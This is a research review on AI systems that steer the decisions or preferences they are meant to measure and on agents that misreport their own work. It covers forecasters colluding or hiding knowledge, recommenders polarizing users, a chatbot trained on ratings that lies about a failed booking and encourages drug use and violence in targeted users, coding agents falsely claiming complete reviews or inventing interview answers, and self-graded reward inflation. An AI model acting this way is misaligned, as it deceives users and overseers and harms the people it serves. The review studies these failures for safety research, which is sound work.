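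Hudson made the model compete with itself in two ways. One version scored the model against an identical copy that stayed fixed during that training step. The other used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. In both versions, accuracy kept improving, both on the actions taken and on all eight possible actions, and utility kept rising.

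Another experiment began with a model that had already learned to steer. Competing with an identical copy reduced the steering about as effectively as training that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice. The dropout version reduced it faster and further than that training, and left the decision maker better off. The results held when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts, or added more forecasters.

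Hudson reports these results as curves and doesn't state how large the gains are. The experiments show that the method can work when training pushes hard towards steering, but they don't compare it with choosing actions at random and dividing the scores, or with rewarding forecasters based on utility. The decision maker in the main experiments also gave every action some chance of being chosen, so those experiments don't directly test the theorem about always taking the best action.

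### Unequal information, copies and collusion

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that the rival wrongly believes that A's chance is 0.4 and B's is 0.45, and reports those numbers. If the first AI reports the true 0.5 for A, the manager hires A, and the AI wins by only 0.020 because the rival was nearly right about A. If it also reports 0.4 for A, the manager hires B because of the rival's 0.45 for B. The first AI, which reports the true 0.25 for B, now wins by 0.086. So it does better by hiding what it knows about A, and the manager gets the worse developer.

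Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in a market that pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. Suppose the market's forecast is 60% for A and 80% for B, and a trader believes that A's chance is 70%. Correcting A's forecast honestly earns nothing, because the manager still hires B. The trader does better by also lowering B's forecast below 70%, so that the manager hires A and the trader is paid for the correction. In both cases the forecaster steers the decision towards the option on which it can beat the other forecasters, whether or not that option is easy to predict.

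In a project update on the research-funding site Manifund, Hudson wrote that the project had achieved every hoped-for result except extending the method to forecasters with private information. Differences in information had not mattered in the toy model, but after working on the problem extensively, Hudson thought a theoretical solution was unlikely without unrealistic assumptions. Hudson also considered the problem much less urgent if both forecasters are versions of one model with the same information.

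Two versions of one model satisfy the assumption more closely, but the proof also treats the rival's report as fixed while a forecaster considers changing its own. Training can enforce this by holding the copy fixed. A deployed model that searches for a high-scoring report might instead expect its copy to find the same one. It would then expect a score of zero whatever it reported, so the competition would give it no reason to be honest. Copies also share their mistakes. If both sincerely but wrongly believe that A's chance is 0.2, neither will correct the other.

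Collusion has a similar effect. If two AIs agree to report 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, B gets the job and each AI scores zero, as it would have if both had been honest, so steering the decision neither raises nor lowers their total. Such a pact normally breaks because one of them can win 0.223 by betraying the other, but this doesn't tempt them if they care only about their combined score. Adding a third, honest forecaster with the same information helps, because the other two can't gain at its expense whatever they agree to say.

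All of this assumes that the forecasters care only about their scores. An AI that wanted B to get the job for some other reason could report 0.6 for B and accept a score lower by 0.253. The manager would then hire B no matter how many honest rivals disagreed, because the rule is to act on the most favourable forecast. Averaging over many forecasters would make this manipulation harder but would also bring back the false consensus that no single honest forecaster can break.

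## Recommenders that shape the preferences they measure

If an adviser talks a manager out of hiring developer A, its forecast for A is never tested. A recommender's forecasts for the items it leaves out of a feed also go untested, because people can't click on something they never saw. Unlike the adviser, a recommender can also change what people like through what it shows them.

### How equal tastes drift apart

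A typical recommender shows a user some items, logs which ones the user clicks, treats the clicks as evidence of what the user likes, and retrains on them to choose the next items. It then repeats these steps.

Suppose a user likes football and cooking equally and clicks on 10% of the items about either. The feed holds 100 items a week, and in the first week it happens to contain 60 on football and 40 on cooking, so the user clicks on six football items and four cooking items. If the recommender divided the next week's places in proportion to clicks, the accidental imbalance would persist. Feeds often favour the more-clicked topic more strongly than that, because the highest-scoring items take the top places. If this one divides the places in proportion to the square of the clicks, football gets 69 items in the second week, 84 in the third and 96 in the fourth, even though the user's tastes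 haven't changed. If the first week had contained 60 cooking items instead, cooking would have come to fill the feed.

Dividing clicks by items shown corrects the error, since the rate is 10% for both topics. But suppose a month of football recommendations also makes the user keener on football and less keen on cooking, so the rates become 12% and 8%. The corrected figures now describe the user accurately, but a reader can't tell from them that the recommender caused the difference. Fybish and Susnjak's checklist likewise separates loops that change the data from loops that change the people.

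### What a click can mean

A click log therefore mixes what people already wanted with what they came to want through exposure to the recommendations. Both may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. The log records that someone watched videos until three in the morning, but not whether they wished the next day that they had gone to bed.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as having layers, from momentary urges through practical goals to a person's identity and values. Clicks are probably best at recording the urges. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured how far a feed that maximised engagement differed from news feeds that young adults had arranged themselves. The participants' feeds agreed with the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The difference was greatest at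 the top of the feed, where the engagement feed gave little weight to credibility. People who arrange a feed for researchers may partly choose what they want to be seen choosing, so these feeds aren't a perfect record of considered wishes either.

### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade its users to go to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds reminding viewers that it was late. For about a week, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. It stopped the boost for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. An average user receives about 400 videos a day, so the boost directly changed very little of their feed.

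The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the boosted users and 2.3% of the others received a reminder. During the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. Its total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0% higher for six weeks after the boost ended, and its late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

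Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. Users responded to the reminders, and the recommender learned from their response. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9% above its usual level, and the share about books was 2.4% below. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain the most. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, stayed the same.

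Because the platform assigned the boost at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the boost raised use. The evidence for how it did so is weaker. Users also became more likely to watch what the feed offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this mainly to better matching, but they cannot fully rule out that users grew more attached to the platform. They report that recommendations of celebrity content rose most among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of it, but the differences by prior exposure are not statistically significant. The comparison may understate the total effect, because both groups shared one recommender and the second group's feeds could have changed too.

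The researchers say the recommender found an existing taste rather than creating a new one, but a log of viewing time would look much the same either way. No one measured whether users were glad of the extra viewing, which the campaign's stated purpose was to reduce.

### Feeds and political attitudes

Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram restored chronological order, disabled reshares or reduced posts from like-minded sources, and found no effect on political polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger changes for longer. It randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five new ones. A browser extension changed what participants saw for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One new ranking replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans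 and Democrats would find valuable.

Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That gap has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the effect equals about two and a half years of change. On the researchers' broader polarization index, the effect was only 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being and news knowledge did not measurably change. The researchers had planned ten main outcomes and the polarization result cleared the 5% threshold, so the study should be repeated before anyone relies on the exact size of that result. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably reduced the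 effect.

So ranking can change attitudes a little, but this experiment does not show that the platforms' own recommenders earn reward by changing them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment closer to that question. Personalizing a ranking while rewarding engagement increased polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

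### Why a long horizon rewards steering

Changing a user increases a recommender's reward only if that reward covers the period in which the change has its effect. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) illustrates this with a simple simulation in which a recommender offers a user 30 articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Right-wing articles make this user more partisan, until the chance of clicking on a left-wing article reaches 75%.

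Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article adds five percentage points to that chance. Thirty left-wing articles would then get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get 0.7 + 17.25 = 17.95 clicks. A recommender rewarded for the whole session does better by first showing seven articles the user mostly doesn't want. One rewarded only for the next click would never do this, because each right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer clicks on average than a left-wing one would.

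Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a long-horizon recommender by Q-learning on simulated users. It learned to exploit polarization with every type of user except centrists. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics and the second quarter to show them mostly right-wing articles, which made its later left-wing recommendations more successful. They had built the polarizing effect into the simulated users, so the result shows that a learner will find and use such an effect, but not how strong the effect is in people.

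Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared the two reward horizons in another simulation, where users with certain tastes were easier to predict. The long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for one rewarded click by click. When the researchers rescored the same recommendations by users' initial tastes, the long-horizon recommender got −0.08 and the click-by-click one got 1.99. The long-horizon recommender had led users to enjoy things they would have been indifferent to at the start. The click-by-click recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

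### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Some of the same researchers later studied chatbots, where a thumbs-up serves the same role as a click. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Admitting the error brought bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft among users who wanted approval for them.

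The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, showed no difference between this chatbot and the original.

Adding ordinary safety examples improved scores on the standard tests but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

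These conversations had only one or two turns, but the short horizon offered no protection because the chatbot could influence a user and collect the rating within one exchange. The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Its simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, and Williams and colleagues argue only that some small minority of real people might do the same.

Research on real people suggests that flattery wins approval. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. People trusted the flattering models more, and even a brief conversation with one left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' long-term well-being, notes that OpenAI has had to withdraw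 updates that made its models too flattering.

However, the data that developers train on favors flattery less than this might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. For each, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right. They also varied widely with who was choosing. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points among visitors voting on the open Chatbot Arena, but −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries.

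Information about the user had a clearer effect. Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Those models were not trained on that user's ratings, so the rise is not evidence of steering. But it means a chatbot that remembers its user already has a cue it could use to target flattery, as the simulated therapist did.

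### Separating measurement from influence

The simplest way to separate measuring preferences from shaping them is a short reward horizon, which removes the reward for showing unwanted articles now to get more clicks later. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, a short-horizon recommender got about a quarter less engagement than a long-horizon one. A short horizon does not distinguish an item that suits the user from one that also hooks them, and it still rewards influence within a single step. Selection between models can also restore the longer-term incentive, as it did in the earlier tests for hidden incentives.

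Random exposure addresses the measurement problem. If the recommender shows cooking in a random 4% of places, an analyst can count each cooking click 25 times and recover the comparison with football. However, users see some irrelevant items, and the estimates depend heavily on a few clicks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this kind of correction at YouTube. As with the lender's logs, it works only for videos the old system had some chance of showing.

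Showing people random items measures their current tastes, including any changes the feed has already caused. The random items can also influence people, and *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites evidence that people tend to follow recommendations even when they are random. To estimate how exposure changed tastes, a platform would have to give randomly chosen groups different feeds for several weeks and then offer both groups the same items. It would knowingly be giving some people a worse feed, and it would have to keep the groups from influencing each other through a shared model.

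A platform can also ask people what they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants answered a survey about their values, and the researchers used the answers to reorder posts from each participant's own Twitter feed. Participants then saw the reordered posts beside the engagement ranking, without labels. Surveys get closer than clicks to what people want on reflection, but answers are hard to collect. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. A survey also can't distinguish a wish the user already had from one that the feed taught them and they now sincerely hold. And once a recommender's reward depends on the answers, it can also earn that reward by changing what users say they want.

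Carroll and colleagues tried penalising changes in taste. Their recommender's reward was the sum of how much users would enjoy its choices given their current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. For the long-horizon recommender, this raised the score under initial tastes from −0.08 to 6.21 but lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes the drop in engagement as slight, but few platforms would consider a 30% loss slight.

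These figures come from a version with perfect knowledge of how users' tastes change. A real platform would have to learn that from its logs, and the learned version's estimates were too high. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's score under random-feed tastes at 2.05, but the true value was −1.09, although it still ranked the penalised recommender higher. The penalty also treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike, so a feed that gave someone a lasting love of chemistry would lose reward for it.

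### Not counting what the system gains by changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the long horizon but leave out any reward that arrives through a change in the user. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. Users' tastes are an example. The designer chooses a default action, estimates how tastes would develop after it, and uses those tastes to score every other action:

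score of action *a* = expected clicks if the system does *a* but tastes develop as they would under the default.

Suppose that the left-wing user's tastes would stay the same under the default. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones now score 0.7 + 9.2 = 9.9, while 30 left-wing articles still score 12, so the recommender no longer gets a higher score by polarizing the user.

The paper illustrates the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent can clear it by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, this second agent takes the short way. A recommender of this kind would likewise respond to a change in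 taste but would have no reason to cause one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news recommender from the research on hidden incentives. It slowed but did not stop the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Context swapping, the earlier remedy that moves learners between environments, slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more drift because it made the recommendations more accurate.

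Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if unintended influence is mostly harmless, a condition the paper calls *stability*. That condition would fail if the content that most interested some users also happened to radicalise them. The method ignores both this harm and harmless drift, so it cannot distinguish them. It also requires a simulation of users, because experiments alone cannot isolate these effects over more than one step.

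The repair by Everitt and colleagues uses a separate model to predict clicks from the user's original opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that someone who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting an outdated feed. Updating the model regularly would fix that, but it would also incorporate every change the recommender had already caused.

### The missing neutral baseline

Kanwal and Tran's account of preferences suggests a more basic objection, that there may be no untouched preferences to protect. People form preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when its results are described as survival rates than as equivalent death rates. On this view, every feed and survey helps to form the preferences it measures.

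Carroll and colleagues call the tastes that develop under a random feed "natural", but they offer the feed only as a stand-in for a user who could see everything and choose freely. If 80% of a platform's videos are about football, a random feed will be mostly football too, so it isn't a neutral baseline. They therefore treat a large shift in tastes away from several plausible baselines as a reason to investigate a recommender, even if none of the baselines is neutral. Kanwal and Tran would instead judge how preferences change, asking whether the changes are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This avoids choosing a baseline, but someone still has to measure endorsement, which a recommender could also influence.

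The objection is less damaging for a designer who mainly wants to remove the incentive. If the default in a path-specific objective is independent of the action the system is now choosing, the system gains nothing by changing the user's tastes, even if the default isn't neutral. But the default still affects what people see. If it were the football-heavy random feed, the recommender would choose items for the football fan each user would have become under that feed, so it would probably show them more football.

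## How accurate AI agents are about their own work

Researchers can check a coding agent's report against its transcript, whereas nobody can observe what a user's tastes would have been without a recommender. Several studies from 2026 made this check and found rates of false or misleading reports from 0.1% to 80%. Most of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which runs they included.

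### Reviews that skipped files

In their test, OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues ask an agent to review a set of files and explain how it scoped the review. The test has five tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files for each task fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so lack of room can't explain a skipped file.

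The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

The researchers measured coverage without relying on any model's judgment. For each file, they listed the lines that appear in no other file, and they counted the file as touched if at least one of those lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. They also counted reading by *subagents*, the helpers that an agent can start. This criterion is lenient, because a long file counts as touched even if the agent searches for a keyword and sees only one line of it. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

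A language model then compared each agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. In the 774 incomplete runs, agents

- falsely claimed a complete review in 409 (52.8%),
- said nothing about the gap in 213 (27.5%), and
- admitted the gap in 152 (19.6%).

Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading, which gives 80.4%. Counting silence seems fair here, because the prompt asked the agent to describe the scope of its review.

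The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, but the ranking depends heavily on whether silence counts as misleading. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but said nothing in 65.9%, while Opus 5 made a false claim in 59.0% and was never silent. Grok-4.6 therefore looks far more honest than Opus 5 if only false claims count, but less honest if silence counts too. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more candid about files they had left unread.

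In another 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Agents with subagents were more likely to touch every file. But 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, the share was higher than without subagents, possibly because agents repeat what their subagents report. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

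Each task also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. The misses came mostly from not reading, not from the false claims themselves. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the rest. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. Their rate was probably higher in part because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

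These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large, interconnected sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to all agent tasks. They designed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Claude models. Some models may also have recognised that they were being tested and behaved differently.

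### Reports from real sessions

Yang and colleagues studied ordinary use by drawing 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log. They took one report per session where they could, and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One author checked the claims in each report against what the agent had done and seen before writing it, and another verified the result. A claim was *unfaithful* if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

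By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The true share may be higher, because claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the records were not counted as unfaithful.

To find out what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers used a different sample: 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded were false or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories, and some claims fit more than one:

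- **Overstated success (69.3%).** The agent announces a result that it has not established. One agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding, but the page's own searches still asked for 100.
- **Misreported observations (13.3%).** The agent gives a wrong number, action or test result. One agent cut a code checker's output down to a line confirming that the check had run, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error.
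- **Faulty explanations (12.4%).** The agent presents a guess as an established cause, or states a false rule. One agent blamed silent audio on a particular component, although nothing it had observed singled out that component.
- **Misattributed evidence (8.3%).** The agent credits a real result to the wrong thing. One agent pushed a fix and announced that the live service was healthy, but the health check concerned the version without the fix.

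An agent can do much of a task correctly and still be wrong when it reports that the task is finished. In one case, an agent had to update a pull request (a proposed set of changes to a project) that came from a contributor's own copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done." The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried pushing to a branch with the expected name, but the pull request didn't change. It then discovered that it had been pushing to the main project, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's copy. It pushed the changes there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone. The tests and the first push had succeeded, but neither was evidence that the changes had reached the pull request.

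Resolving a challenged report typically took three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes.

The four percentages describe only errors that users noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents fail people. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they thought were hardest to notice. If they are right, a sample drawn from complaints will underrepresent serious failures.

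### How a third becomes two percent

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined the same public collection and Transluce's own coding sessions, about 8,600 sessions in all. A language model judged whether the agent had *oversold* its work anywhere in a session. Overselling meant that a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would believe the work was materially better, more complete or better tested than the evidence supported. It counted only if the agent could easily have made an accurate statement instead.

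Transluce found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, close to the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues found. It classed only 1.8% as severe. An instance was severe if it had serious consequences, as when an agent hid that untested code was live, or if it was flagrant, as when an agent invented evidence or made a claim that its own reasoning had identified as false.

Two examples from the judge's instructions show the difference between severe and non-severe cases. In the non-severe case, an agent listed a new sidebar link under "Verified working", although it had never seen the page, which was behind a login. The agent had written the link and put it online, and the user could check it at a glance. In the severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a choice each time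 and saved them all in a file that other agents would treat as settled.

Other rules widened the gap between the two figures. The judge scored each session at its worst point, so a false claim counted as overselling even if the agent later corrected it. For severity, the judge had to treat unknown consequences as harmless, and a second model argued against every severe verdict. Transcripts often don't show how much a skipped test mattered. The 1.8% is therefore closer to the share of sessions with provable serious misconduct than to the share in which a false report did damage.

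That figure also applies only to SWE-chat. In Transluce's own sessions, the judge found overselling in 5.7% and severe overselling in 0.1%, so the severe rate for both collections together is about 1%. The models, tasks and users may all have contributed to the gap between the collections, and the study can't separate their effects.

| Sample | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench runs with an unread file | False claim or silence | 80.4% |
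| All OverclaimBench runs | False claim or silence | 54.6% |
| All OverclaimBench runs | False claim of a complete review | 35.9% |
| SWE-chat, one report per session | At least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| SWE-chat, whole sessions | Any overselling | 34.7% |
| SWE-chat, whole sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions | Any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce's own sessions | Severe overselling | 0.1% |

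Three of the rates are close to 36%, partly by coincidence. Transluce judged whole sessions, which contain more claims than one report, and this should raise its figure. But its judge ignored claims too minor to mislead anyone, which should lower it. The studies also covered different models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced nearly four fifths of the SWE-chat sessions that Transluce judged for overselling, while OverclaimBench tested Opus 5 and other newer Claude models.

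Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, which found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misbehaviour. That figure is a share of the misbehaviour found, not of all sessions.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The failure rate looks even higher when agents write research papers. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems, and a language model judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on integrity. Commentators tended to call these failures fabrication.

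Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. About four in five of the numbers that lacked proper support did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, metric or run than the one the paper named. For example, an agent might compute an accuracy for one model and report it for another. The judge also checked for overt cheating, such as hard-coded results, and almost never found any.

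The overall failure rate also depends on the judge. When the researchers had a model from another company regrade 30 papers under the same instructions, it passed twice as many as the original judge.

A misplaced number is not necessarily an honest mistake. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite another study in which agents repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this barely or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it. Each number was real, but little of the claimed improvement remained without this selection.

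### A laboratory's estimate of its own automation

Anthropic has used its models to assess their own contribution to research across the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that AI companies could publish, including how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February.

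A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how the company carried out these tasks and how much of the work AI did.
4. A separate Claude model graded the level of automation, on a scale that the research group Epoch AI had proposed. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

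Work counts as led by AI if the model does most of it from high-level instructions while people only supervise. Over 90% of the work reached at least collaboration, the grade below "led", and none reached full autonomy.

At least 64% of the work was therefore just below the threshold, and a slightly generous grader could raise the 26% considerably. Consistent generosity would distort the size of the estimate more than the direction of the trend. A grader could make this error even with no reward at stake. Two Claude models may share blind spots, and if the work records include agents' summaries of their own work, any overclaims in those summaries can carry over into the estimate.

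METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the broader question with access to Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up research, rather than how much of it AI leads. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

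METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These conclusions neither confirm nor contradict the 26% figure. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations lasting access so they can monitor figures like this one.

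### Why agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues offer two training-based explanations for what they observed. One is that graders reward work that looks successful. Suppose a grader reads only the closing report, and gives 1 point to a review that appears complete and 0.6 to one that admits a gap. If the grader catches a false claim of completeness with probability *c* and gives it nothing, the false claim earns 1 − *c* on average, which is more than an honest admission earns whenever *c* is below 0.4. Developers often give one reward for an entire run, so a high score also reinforces any false statement in the run.

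OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure.

The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change. On OverclaimBench, they falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs and were misleading in 93.6%. The figures for the other nine models combined are 54.6% and 75.1%, so the GPT-5.6 models made false claims somewhat less often but much more often failed to mention that their review was incomplete. We can't conclude that OpenAI's remedy failed, because nobody ran o3 on the same tasks for comparison. A model may also learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that it skipped part of a feasible one.

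The other explanation is that, in training, the model always finished the work it reported as done. If the training tasks were short enough for the model to finish every time, "do the work and report it" and "report the work as done" earned the same reward, so training could not favour one over the other. The difference appeared only when users assigned longer jobs. Predictors trained on events they cannot influence have the same gap in their training.

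Plain error is a simpler possibility, since an agent may miscount, misread a result or lose track of what it has done. Error fits the misplaced numbers in the research papers and the agent that pushed to the wrong repository, but it fits OverclaimBench less well. If agents were just losing track of a file or two, most false claims of a complete review should come from agents that had read nearly everything, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material made the claim about as often. Error also can't account for a session Zhang quotes, in which an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test and then announced that the tests had been converted.

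A developer with access to the training setup could test whether pressure from graders causes overclaiming, which Smyth and colleagues did not do. The developer would write an honest report and an overstated report about the same unfinished run, then have the training grader score both. Yang and colleagues propose a similar comparison for evaluations. They add an excessively cautious report, because a score that only penalises false claims would reward an agent for leaving out real progress.

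If the overstated report scores higher, the grader rewards apparent success. If the honest report scores at least as well, the developer should check whether training included any unfinished runs. If it didn't, adding longer tasks should reduce overclaiming. But if the grader can't detect false claims, longer tasks would probably increase overclaiming, because the model would have more chances to be rewarded for it.

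To test whether a false report is simply a mistake, the developer could show the agent a list of the files it hasn't opened, just before it writes the report. If the agent still claims a complete review, it hasn't merely lost track. If it corrects the claim, the result is harder to interpret, because the list might also suggest to the agent that someone is checking.

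## Getting an honest self-assessment from an AI

If a training grader gives overstated reports higher scores, the developer has to change how training uses the reports. The developer first has to decide whether the model's assessment of its own work should affect the reward for that work. If it doesn't, the developer can still reward the assessment separately for honesty. The assessment also has to be checked, and the cheapest checker is usually another copy of the same model.

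### Keeping the grade out of the reward

*Decoupling* means keeping a report out of the calculation of the reward for the work it describes. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, measured how much difference it makes. (*Wireheading* is manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.) They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions:

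- **Control.** The model does the task, and an external measure of quality sets the reward.
- **Honest.** The model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the external measure still sets the reward.
- **Selfgrade.** The model's own grade is the reward.

The last two conditions used the same prompts, so they differed only in whether the grade controlled the reward. The tasks were judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The external measure for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of a reference summary.

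Grade inflation is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the self-grade was the reward and about 0.55 when the training ignored the self-grade. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy in the Control condition was about 0.20. So the model overrated its summaries and didn't learn to write good ones. Inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer was less debatable. In the Honest condition, inflation was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic.

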